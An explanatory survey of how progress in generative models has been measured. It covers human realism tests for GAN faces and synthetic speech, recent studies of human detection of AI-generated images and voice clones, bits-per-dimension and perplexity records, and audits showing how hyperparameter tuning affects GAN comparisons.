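*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test and applied it to GANs from 2017 and 2018. In the main version, a rater on Amazon Mechanical Turk sees 50 generated images and 50 real ones from the model's training set. The rater knows the proportions, has no time limit and earns two cents for each correct answer. Thirty raters judge each model, giving 3,000 answers per model. Resampling the raters 10,000 times showed that the uncertainty in the scores began to level off at around thirty raters. Testing one model took each rater about ten minutes and cost about $60 in total.

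Raters first had to pass a qualification test of 50 real images and 50 generated ones, the latter drawn equally from several GANs. They had to identify at least 65% of each kind correctly, and Zhou and colleagues estimated that someone guessing would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The test excluded careless workers but also careful people who were bad at the task, so the general public would probably have made more mistakes than these raters.

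A second version measures how long people need to see an image to judge whether it is real. Each image first appears for 500 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns that stop the rater from processing it further. The exposure then varies between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds depending on the rater's answers, until it settles near the shortest exposure at which the rater is right about three quarters of the time. This version takes an hour per rater and costs about $360 per model. It ranked the face models in the same order as the cheaper version, except that it could not separate the two weakest.

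| Model | Date of model | Face size (pixels) | Human error rate | Generated faces judged real | Real faces judged generated | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | April 2017 | 64 | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 43.6 |
| BEGAN | March 2017 | 64 | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 67.7 |
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 64 | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | December 2018 | 64 | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 131.7 |
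| StyleGAN, not truncated | December 2018 | 1024 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 4.4 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | December 2018 | 1024 | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% | 13.8 |

All four models in the 64-pixel rows learned from the same celebrity photographs, so they are a much better record of progress than Goodfellow's row of faces. Most of the gain came in the six months between WGAN-GP and Progressive GAN, when raters' error rate rose from 3.8% to 40.3%. The next 14 months added only about ten points, but a better generator could hardly have scored higher than StyleGAN on this test, because raters were close to guessing. They judged 62.2% of StyleGAN's small faces to be real, and 60.7% of the real photographs.

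On 1024-pixel faces from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, StyleGAN reached only 27.6%, even with truncation. Larger pictures give raters more hair, teeth and background to inspect. Shrinking also makes real photographs less convincing, and raters rejected more of the real faces at the smaller size. The two sets of photographs differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to size. Still, the phrase "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", which Brundage and colleagues used ten months before StyleGAN, suited small pictures better than large ones. Raters still recognised more than 70% of StyleGAN's full-size faces as generated.

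Progress was slower on other subjects. Zhou and colleagues tested BigGAN and SN-GAN on five ImageNet classes. Brock and colleagues had identified three of these classes as easy to generate and two as hard.

| Class | SN-GAN | BigGAN, not truncated | BigGAN, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 12.0% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| Samoyed (a dog breed) | 5.8% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Library | 13.6% | 22.9% | 17.4% |
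| French horn | 3.6% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Baseball player | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Averaged over the five classes, the human error rate was 7.6% for SN-GAN and 14.4% for untruncated BigGAN. BigGAN did clearly better on the three easy classes but no better on baseball players, which raters identified correctly about 98% of the time. BigGAN's much higher Inception Score is an average over all classes, so it doesn't show which classes had not visibly improved. Truncation raised that score but did not reliably change the raters' error rate.

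On CIFAR-10, raters' error rate was 13.2% for WGAN-GP, 14.5% for BEGAN, 14.8% for Progressive GAN and 23.3% for StyleGAN. Only StyleGAN's rate was clearly different from the others. Over the 20 months from WGAN-GP to StyleGAN, the error rate rose 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 47 points on small faces. StyleGAN's 23.3% is barely above the 21.3% that Salimans and colleagues recorded in 2016, but the comparison is biased against StyleGAN, which used no class labels and was judged by raters who had passed a qualification test.

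### Human judgment and the FID

Zhou and colleagues also compared their six face results with the FID. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. Since a good model has a high human error rate and a low FID, perfect agreement would give −1. Ranking the six results from lowest to highest on each measure gives squared differences totaling 36, so $\rho = 1 - 216/210 = -0.029$, or practically no correlation.

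That correlation depends heavily on one model. Truncated StyleGAN on small faces had both the highest human error rate and the worst FID, 131.7. Without it, the squared rank differences still add up to 36, but with five models the correlation becomes $1 - 216/120 = -0.8$, which is fairly strong agreement. Truncation is unlikely to be the whole reason for such a high FID, since it raised the FID on the large faces only from 4.4 to 13.8. The comparison also mixes two datasets, although FIDs are comparable only within one. The FID can therefore rank the most convincing model last, but six results are too few to show that it is generally unrelated to human judgments. Across the ImageNet classes, the correlation was −0.282, which is weak but in the expected direction.

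Human ratings and FID are likely to disagree sometimes because they measure different things. Truncation made StyleGAN's large faces more convincing but worsened its FID, because it reduced variety, which FID penalises but a rater judging one face at a time can easily miss. Neither measure can detect memorised images.

### Synthetic speech

Researchers working on speech mostly used a different kind of test, in which listeners rate how natural a clip sounds from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating is called the mean opinion score. Listeners don't have to say whether the speaker is human, so a system could score as well as recorded speech and still be recognisable as a machine.

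van den Oord and colleagues tested WaveNet in this way in September 2016, with 100 sentences that were not in its training data. Paid native speakers gave each clip eight ratings, and the researchers discarded the 40% or so from people who weren't wearing headphones. In English, WaveNet scored 4.21 and recordings of the original speaker 4.55. The best earlier system, which joined together short pieces of recorded speech (concatenative synthesis), scored 3.86. WaveNet thus halved the gap to recorded speech, from 0.69 to 0.34. In Mandarin the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13. The Mandarin recordings themselves scored slightly higher after compression to 8 bits (4.25) than before it (4.21), so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

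WaveNet needed other programs to work out the pronunciation, timing and pitch of each sentence. Fifteen months later, *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Tacotron 2, which learned these directly from text and recordings. One network turns the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment, and a modified WaveNet turns the spectrogram into sound. Tacotron 2 scored 4.526, compared with 4.582 for recordings.

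| Date of test | System | Rating | Recorded speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Concatenative | 3.86 | 4.55 | 0.69 |
| September 2016 | WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.55 | 0.34 |
| December 2017 | Concatenative | 4.166 | 4.582 | 0.416 |
| December 2017 | WaveNet | 4.341 | 4.582 | 0.241 |
| December 2017 | Tacotron 2 | 4.526 | 4.582 | 0.056 |
| November 2018 | WaveNet | 3.885 | 4.274 | 0.389 |

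The last row comes from *WaveGlow* (2018), whose raters judged how pleasant the clips were. In that test, real speech scored lower than Tacotron 2 had a year earlier. The first version of Tacotron scored 3.82 in *Tacotron* (2017) and 4.00 in the test by Shen and colleagues, a difference three times as large as the gap between Tacotron 2 and recordings. Systems can be compared within one test, but ratings from different tests don't give a rate of progress. Subtracting the score for recorded speech doesn't fully solve the problem, since the gap between recordings and concatenative synthesis shrank from 0.69 to 0.416 between tests.

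Shen and colleagues also had raters compare Tacotron 2 with recordings of the same sentences, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.27, a small but statistically significant preference for the recordings, which raters attributed mainly to occasional mispronunciations. The near tie in the ratings held only for sentences like those in the training data, 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.148, about the same as WaveNet's 4.137. In another set of 100 sentences, Shen and colleagues found 23 with unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch.

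### How well people detect generated images and voices now

By 2025 most image generators were no longer GANs. Many were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. People could request almost any picture by describing it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, human accuracy often approaches chance as generators improve. However, results vary too much between experiments to show a simple downward trend in accuracy.

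*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the highest recent accuracy, 85.2%, which is an error rate of about 15%. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, which were either real photographs from FFHQ or versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. In HYPE, which also used real photographs from FFHQ, the error rate for StyleGAN was 27.6%. If these two error rates were treated as a series, they would mean that generated portraits had become easier to recognise since 2018.

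One likely reason is that StyleGAN, which was trained on FFHQ, reproduced the look of that dataset's amateur snapshots, while ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 have looks of their own. "Painting-like appearance" was among the cues Kim and Kim's participants reported most often. People have also had years to get used to generated images, and participants who had seen more of them did somewhat better. A human error rate depends on both the generator and the viewers, so it can fall even while the generator improves.

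Microsoft's online quiz produced similar results. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed 287,000 judgments that 12,500 people made in August 2024 and found that 62% were correct. About two thirds of the images were generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored higher. Players were right less than half the time on faces made by GANs, but did better on images from the newer DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like style of the newer systems, though they caution that they did not choose equally difficult images from each generator. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, also say that GAN faces are hard to detect and that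 people often judge them more realistic than real ones.

People's accuracy can range from near chance to well above it, depending on which images they are shown. Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult Midjourney pictures for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 people got 54% right. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), accuracy was 76% on generated images and 74% on photographs, but accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports accuracy of 69% for everyday scenes and 60% for more unusual ones. Its participants' accuracy on generated images rose from 42% to 56% after some practice.

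Accuracy also depends on the viewer. In a follow-up, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties averaged 65.9%. The 19 AI models tested on 198 of the portraits scored between 58.3% and 92.8%, so the images were not trivially easy. The best score, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, was higher than the average of every human age group.

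Researchers now ask listeners directly whether a voice is real. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 people. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the copies, an error rate of about 36%, and did better on longer clips. In a separate experiment, listeners heard a real voice and its copy one after the other and judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time.

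Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that copied voices could sound as real as human ones but, unlike some generated faces, did not seem more real. They removed breaths and background noise from both kinds of recording, which may have taken away useful clues. Each copy needed only about four minutes of the speaker's recordings, compared with the 24.6 hours used to train Tacotron 2, although the cloning service relied on an existing large voice model.

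## Prediction scores for images and text

The Inception Score, the FID and human raters all evaluate a model's output. If a model assigns probabilities to data, researchers can also test it without generating any images. They hold back part of the data before training, then measure how much probability the trained model assigns to those unseen examples. The probability of new photographs should be high if the model has learned what photographs look like. A model that only stores its training set would do very well on the FID but fail this test, because it assigns almost no probability to new photographs.

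### Bits per dimension

A 32×32 colour photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. For images, the usual score is the average number of bits per number:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x), \qquad D = 3072$$

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a model gives three successive colour values probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, they score 1, 3 and 4 bits, an average of 2.67. Uniform guessing gives every value a probability of 1/256 and scores 8. Van den Oord and colleagues explain in the PixelRNN paper that the score is also the number of bits a compression program based on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 photograph shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 1,152.

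A model that treats colour values as continuous could get an arbitrarily good score by putting an extremely narrow spike of probability density on each whole number. Researchers prevent this by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the score on the noisy data is never better than the corresponding model's score on the original whole numbers.

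The continuous models in the record below are flows, which are networks made of reversible steps. A flow turns an image $x$ into numbers $z$ that follow a simple distribution, and running it backwards turns random numbers into an image. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, split the colour values into two halves at each step. One half stays as it is, and a neural network uses it to compute an amount to add to the other half. Subtracting the same amount undoes the step, however complicated the network is. The probability density of an image is then exact:

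$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for the way the network stretches or squeezes the space of images.

Dinh and colleagues reported a log-likelihood of 5,371.78 on CIFAR-10, using natural logarithms and colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On that scale neighbouring colour values are 1/128 apart, so the probability of a value is its density times 1/128, which adds $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits. The score is therefore

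$$7 - \frac{5371.78}{3072 \times \ln 2} = 7 - 2.52 = 4.48 \text{ bits per dimension}$$

If the values had run from 0 to 1, the same model's log-likelihood would have been about 7,501. Measuring in bits per dimension removes this dependence on scale.

### The record on CIFAR-10

| Date | Model | Kind | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Equal probability for every value | – | 8.00 |
| – | Multivariate Gaussian | – | 4.70 |
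| October 2014 | NICE | Flow | 4.48 |
| January 2016 | PixelRNN | One pixel at a time | 3.00 |
| May 2016 | Real NVP | Flow | 3.49 |
| January 2017 | PixelCNN++ | One pixel at a time | 2.92 |
| December 2017 | PixelSNAIL | One pixel at a time | 2.85 |
| July 2018 | Glow | Flow | 3.35 |

NICE was only slightly better than a multivariate Gaussian, which captures only the average of each value and how the values vary together. PixelRNN was a large improvement, although part of the fall from 4.48 came before it. Van den Oord and colleagues list a 2015 model at 3.47, a figure they received privately.

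Later gains were small. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016), a hybrid of an autoencoder and a pixel-by-pixel model, reached 2.95. *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) replaced PixelRNN's 256 separate probabilities for each colour value with a mixture of smooth curves, so the network no longer had to learn that 127 is close to 128. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. *PixelSNAIL* (Chen, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) added attention, so each prediction could draw directly on distant pixels.

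The score is an average over the 3,072 values in an image, so a small drop can reflect a very large change in probability. From PixelRNN to PixelSNAIL it fell by only 0.15 bits per value, or 461 bits per image. PixelSNAIL therefore gives a typical test photograph about $2^{461}$ times the probability that PixelRNN does.

Flows could generate an image in a single pass, though they did not set records after 2016. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) extended NICE by letting each step rescale values as well as shift them. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) also let the network learn how to mix the colour channels between steps. Glow could produce a 256×256 image in about 130 milliseconds on one graphics card.

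Some differences in the table come from how the models were scored and what data they were trained on. When Salimans and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ as a continuous model with added noise, its score worsened from 2.92 to 3.11. That 0.19 change is larger than the gain from PixelRNN to PixelSNAIL. It suggests that the flows are at a disadvantage, since their scores rely on the same noise. On the other hand, Dinh and colleagues trained Real NVP on both the original photographs and mirrored copies, while van den Oord and colleagues used only the originals.

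Papers also copy one another's scores unreliably. The PixelRNN paper lists an early diffusion model at 4.20, but the PixelCNN++ paper lists it at 5.40. *Image Generation Models* (2026) credits the score of 3.00 to PixelCNN, a faster relative of PixelRNN that actually scored 3.14.

### Perplexity

Language models predict the next word instead of the next colour value, and researchers usually report the result as perplexity. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, use the standard formula for a test text of $N$ words:

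$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right) = 2^{\,\text{bits per word}}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. These correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits, an average of 3 bits per word, so the perplexity is $2^3 = 8$. Choosing among eight equally likely words at each step would give the same perplexity. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity gives the average bits per word again, $\log_2 8 = 3$.

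The same gain looks larger in perplexity than in bits. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) started from a model that counts sequences of up to five words and had a perplexity of 67.6. Combining several models lowered perplexity by 35%, to 43.8, but lowered bits per word by only 10%, from 6.08 to 5.45.

### The records on text

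Penn Treebank, the smallest of the three main benchmarks, has about a million words of newspaper text and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The One Billion Word benchmark has about 800 million words of news and a vocabulary of 793,471. WikiText-103, from 2016, has 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. The table gives results for single models that do not adapt to the test text.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
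|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | September 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | 6.29 |
| Penn Treebank | December 2015 | LSTM with revised dropout | 73.4 | 6.20 |
| Penn Treebank | November 2017 | LSTM with mixed outputs | 54.4 | 5.77 |
| One Billion Word | December 2013 | Recurrent network with word counts | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| One Billion Word | February 2016 | LSTM reading words by letter | 30.0 | 4.91 |
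| One Billion Word | September 2018 | Transformer | 23.0 | 4.52 |
| WikiText-103 | December 2016 | Convolutional network | 37.2 | 5.22 |
| WikiText-103 | September 2018 | Transformer | 18.7 | 4.22 |

The Penn Treebank series starts with *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), which introduced a way of applying dropout to LSTMs. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) improved on it with a different form of dropout and also averaged the predictions of many randomly thinned copies of the network. Six months later, *Zoneout* (2016) reported an improvement over its own baseline from 78.4 to 77.4, but this was not a record. The 2017 figure comes from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which combined several probability distributions over the next word. With good tuning, ordinary LSTMs could also match several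 newer designs.

Jozefowicz and colleagues reached a perplexity of 30.0 on One Billion Word with about a twentieth of the parameters of the previous best single model. The WikiText-103 series starts with *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016). Both Transformer results come from the revised version of *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018), whose model gives common words more parameters than rare ones. Researchers later used perplexity records like these to estimate how much more efficient language models had become.

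Perplexities from different benchmarks are not comparable, partly because the benchmarks use different vocabularies. Benchmarks usually replace rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easier to predict than the words themselves. If a vocabulary contained only that symbol, every model would have a perfect perplexity of 1. Perplexity also depends on the unit of text. A model that needs one bit for each character has a perplexity of 2 per character, but it needs six bits for a five-letter word and the following space, which is a perplexity of 64 per word. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) therefore converts the results of a character-based model to perplexity per word before comparing it with word-based models.

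Training on more text, particularly text that resembles the test text, can also lower perplexity without any better method, as can combining models. Jozefowicz and colleagues averaged several models to reach 23.7 on One Billion Word in early 2016, close to the 23.0 that a single Transformer reached two and a half years later. A series that mixes single and combined models could therefore show almost no progress between those dates.

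Scores are also harder to compare when a model adapts during the test. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, let an LSTM store words it had recently read and raised their probability when a similar context came up again, which lowered its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 48.7 to 40.8. Yang and colleagues lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank from 54.4 to 47.7 by continuing to update their network on test text it had already predicted. Neither method uses text that the model has yet to predict, so the results are legitimate, but they belong in a separate series from those of fixed models.

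### How fast the bits fell

| Series | Period | Bits at start | Bits at end | Fall per year | Fall per year, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | October 2014 – January 2016 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 1.18 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | January 2016 – December 2017 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Penn Treebank | September 2014 – November 2017 | 6.29 | 5.77 | 0.17 | 3% |
| One Billion Word | December 2013 – February 2016 | 5.68 | 4.91 | 0.36 | 6% |
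| One Billion Word | February 2016 – September 2018 | 4.91 | 4.52 | 0.15 | 3% |
| WikiText-103 | December 2016 – September 2018 | 5.22 | 4.22 | 0.57 | 11% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are in bits per colour value and the others are in bits per word, so only the last column allows even a rough comparison between images and text. After early 2016, three of the series fell by about 3% a year.

Scores on WikiText-103 probably fell faster because its articles are intact, so a model can use earlier paragraphs to make predictions, which favours the Transformer. Chelba and colleagues shuffled the sentences of One Billion Word and warned that it is unsuitable for testing models that follow context from one sentence to the next. Penn Treebank is so small that, according to Jozefowicz and colleagues, results on it depend mainly on avoiding overfitting.

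These percentages probably understate the progress. Even a perfect model could not score zero, because nobody can predict every word of an article or all the noise in a photograph. No one knows the lowest possible score, so a 3% fall might be a large share of the improvement that was still possible.

### Why pictures improved faster than the scores

Face pictures from these years suggested much faster progress than the prediction scores did, partly because GANs produced most of the pictures. GANs assign no probabilities, so StyleGAN and its predecessors don't appear in the CIFAR-10 table. The subject of the pictures also mattered, since human raters saw much less progress on CIFAR-10 than on centred portraits.

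Another reason is that most of the bits encode details people hardly notice. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) measured this in *PixelCNN Models with Auxiliary Variables for Natural Image Modeling* by splitting the task in two. One network modelled a greyscale version of each CIFAR-10 photograph with only 16 levels of brightness, which keeps the shapes of objects. Another network added the colours and fine texture. The greyscale version took 0.459 bits per dimension, and the colours and texture took 2.52, for a total of about 2.98.

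The shapes therefore account for only about 15% of the score, so a model that went from drawing meaningless blobs to drawing convincing dogs might improve its score by just a few hundredths. When Kolesnikov and Lampert gave the second network greyscale versions of real photographs, its coloured results looked as plausible as the originals. Most of the score thus came from a part of the task with little room for visible improvement. Their combined model often produced recognisable cars, dogs and horses, unlike earlier pixel-by-pixel models, although PixelCNN++ had a slightly better score.

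PixelCNN++ provides similar evidence. Salimans and colleagues trained a small version in which each prediction could use only a block of pixels 15 wide and 8 high above the current pixel and a few pixels to its left. It scored 3.03, almost as good as PixelRNN, which can use everything above and to the left, but its samples had no overall structure. Conversely, van den Oord and colleagues had found that on 64×64 ImageNet pictures, a version of PixelRNN that first drew a small image and then enlarged it produced more coherent pictures with about the same likelihood.

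Bits per dimension also doesn't measure the growth in resolution, one of the most visible changes of the period. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger image, so each value is easier to predict, and the score can fall without the model being any better. For example, Kolesnikov and Lampert's face model scored 4.58 at 8×8 pixels and 1.52 at 128×128.

### Good predictions with bad samples

Theis and colleagues showed that a model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce almost nothing but rubbish. Take a good model $p$ and a generator of random noise $q$, and combine them into a model that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. Out of every hundred samples, about 99 are noise. But the probability that the combined model gives to a real photograph $x$ is at least 1% of the probability that $p$ gives it:

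$$\log_2\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\geq\; \log_2 p(x) - \log_2 100$$

The loss is at most $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits for the whole image, or 0.0022 bits per dimension when spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. If $p$ were PixelRNN, its score would rise from 3.00 to 3.002 at most, and the table above would not change.

The same argument works with stored training photographs in place of noise. The combined model then produces realistic pictures 99% of the time, and its score again worsens by at most 0.0022 bits per dimension. A model that only copies stored photographs produces perfect samples but assigns very low likelihood to new images, so a likelihood test can detect it. The test does not detect copying in a model that copies 99% of the time and is a good model otherwise.

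No one would build such a mixture in practice, so the argument proves only that neither quality guarantees the other. Theis and colleagues mention an experiment in which models with higher likelihoods fooled human observers more often, but it used very small image patches, and all the models were trained to maximise likelihood.

Glow shows that likelihood scores and image quality can diverge considerably. Its score on CIFAR-10 was half a bit per dimension worse than PixelSNAIL's, or about 1,500 bits per image, yet Kingma and Dhariwal used the same method to generate realistic-looking 256×256 faces. They sampled these faces at a reduced "temperature" of 0.7, which draws the random inputs from a narrower range. As with truncation, the pictures therefore don't come from quite the same distribution that the likelihood score evaluates. On the more varied images of CIFAR-10, Glow did poorly by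 both measures. *Variational Autoencoders with Normalizing Flow Decoders* (2020) lists its FID as 46.90, worse than the 37.7 of DCGAN from 2015.

Early GAN researchers tried to estimate a likelihood from samples. They generated about 10,000 images, placed a small bell curve around each, and measured how much probability the sum of the curves gave to test images. Theis and colleagues found that this method, the Parzen window estimate, could rank a simple model above real images. On handwritten digits, where a higher score is better, the 2014 GAN scored 225 and real digits scored 243, but a simple method that groups the training images and uses the centre of each group scored 313. The early GAN likelihoods are therefore not a usable starting point for a record of progress.

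A model that makes bad samples can still be useful. When the noise mixture fills in the missing part of a real photograph, $p$ determines nearly all of the answer, because it gives the visible part a much higher probability than $q$ does. Prediction scores can therefore be a better guide to performance on tasks that start from real data than to performance on generating images from scratch.

### GPT and what perplexity left out

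For language models, such tasks include answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tried to improve results on all of these tasks with one model, GPT. They pretrained it on books, then added a small output layer for each task and continued training on that task's labelled examples, with the question, passage and possible answers joined into a single piece of text.

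GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, though many of those results came from systems designed for a particular task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from the previous best of 77.6%, and correctly answered 59.0% of reading questions from school exams, up from 53.3%. It did worse than earlier systems on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, which had only about 2,500 training examples.

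Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also trained the same network on the tasks without first pretraining it on the books. Its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so the gain came largely from pretraining. Keeping the pretraining but replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1.

GPT's perplexity of 18.4 on the book collection showed none of this. The score cannot be compared with the records above, because GPT predicted pieces of words and the other language models of the time used different texts and vocabularies. The researchers had chosen books for their long stretches of connected text. The sentences in One Billion Word are shuffled, so it could not have tested whether a model used such stretches.

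Even on a shared benchmark, perplexity averages over every word, and many words are easy to predict from grammar or the few words before them. Understanding a story might affect only a small share of predictions, just as object shapes account for a small share of the bits in an image. Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that better language models often, but not always, improve results on other tasks.

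Similar gains in prediction can also raise output scores by different amounts. In an image captioning test, *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* reports that dropout lowered perplexity from 8.47 to 7.99 and raised the BLEU score from 23.5 to 24.3. Combining ten models trained without dropout lowered perplexity further, to 7.5, but the BLEU score was only 24.4. The two drops in perplexity were almost equal when measured in bits per word, at 0.08 and 0.09, but BLEU rose by 0.8 points with the first and 0.1 with the second.

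Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested GPT on several tasks without task-specific training, and its results improved steadily as pretraining went on and perplexity fell. Perplexity was therefore still informative about the model's progress, but only tests on the tasks themselves could measure how large the gains were.

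## Whether the gains survived comparison at equal effort

Most of the records above compare each new model with older models that other researchers had tuned. Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Researchers usually try many values for their own method but may copy the older method's score from its paper, so a better score can come from a better method or from more tuning. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried to separate these two effects by retuning old and new methods under the same conditions.

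### Seven GANs on one network

The largest early audit, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017), compared seven GANs that differ mainly in their training objective, or loss. Two used losses from the 2014 GAN paper: the original minimax loss, and the version with stronger gradients that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, now called the non-saturating loss. The other five were newer methods, including Wasserstein GAN, WGAN-GP and BEGAN. All seven used essentially the same small convolutional network, similar to DCGAN, except that BEGAN needs an autoencoder as its discriminator. The study also tested a variational autoencoder as a non-GAN comparison.

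For each method and dataset, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of hyperparameters from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.01 for the learning rate. They computed the FID, for which lower is better, every five passes through the training data and kept the lowest value from each run. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of those 50 runs, without outliers. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor of the time.

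| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss (2014) | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating loss (2014) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
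| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

The ranking depends on the dataset. WGAN-GP was the worst GAN on digits and the best on faces. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and they found no evidence that any consistently beats the non-saturating loss.

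In Lucic and colleagues' table, the 2014 loss does worse than that conclusion suggests. Wasserstein GAN has the lower mean in all four columns, although its lead on digits is only 0.1. The case for calling the methods equal rests more on the results with less tuning. When researchers can try only a few settings, the differences between methods are too small to establish statistically, and a weaker method with a large tuning budget can beat a stronger one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues also took hyperparameter ranges chosen on the clothing images and tested them on the other datasets. The ranges carried over well for the non-saturating loss and less well for Wasserstein GAN.

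Tuning had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. Wasserstein GAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 with its recommended settings and 55.2 after the search. This 99-point difference is about three times the gap between the best and worst GANs in the CIFAR-10 column.

### Reporting the best run

Even with identical settings, the score varies with the random starting weights, so a paper that reports its best run gains an advantage unrelated to its method. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ runs is

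$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest FID of } n \text{ runs}] = \mu - c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ grows slowly with $n$: it is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.74 for 15 and 2.25 for 50. On CIFAR-10 the non-saturating loss has a mean of 58.5 and a spread of 1.9. Its best of 50 runs should therefore score about $58.5 - 2.25 \times 1.9 = 54.2$, which beats Wasserstein GAN's mean of 55.2. About 15 runs would be enough to draw level.

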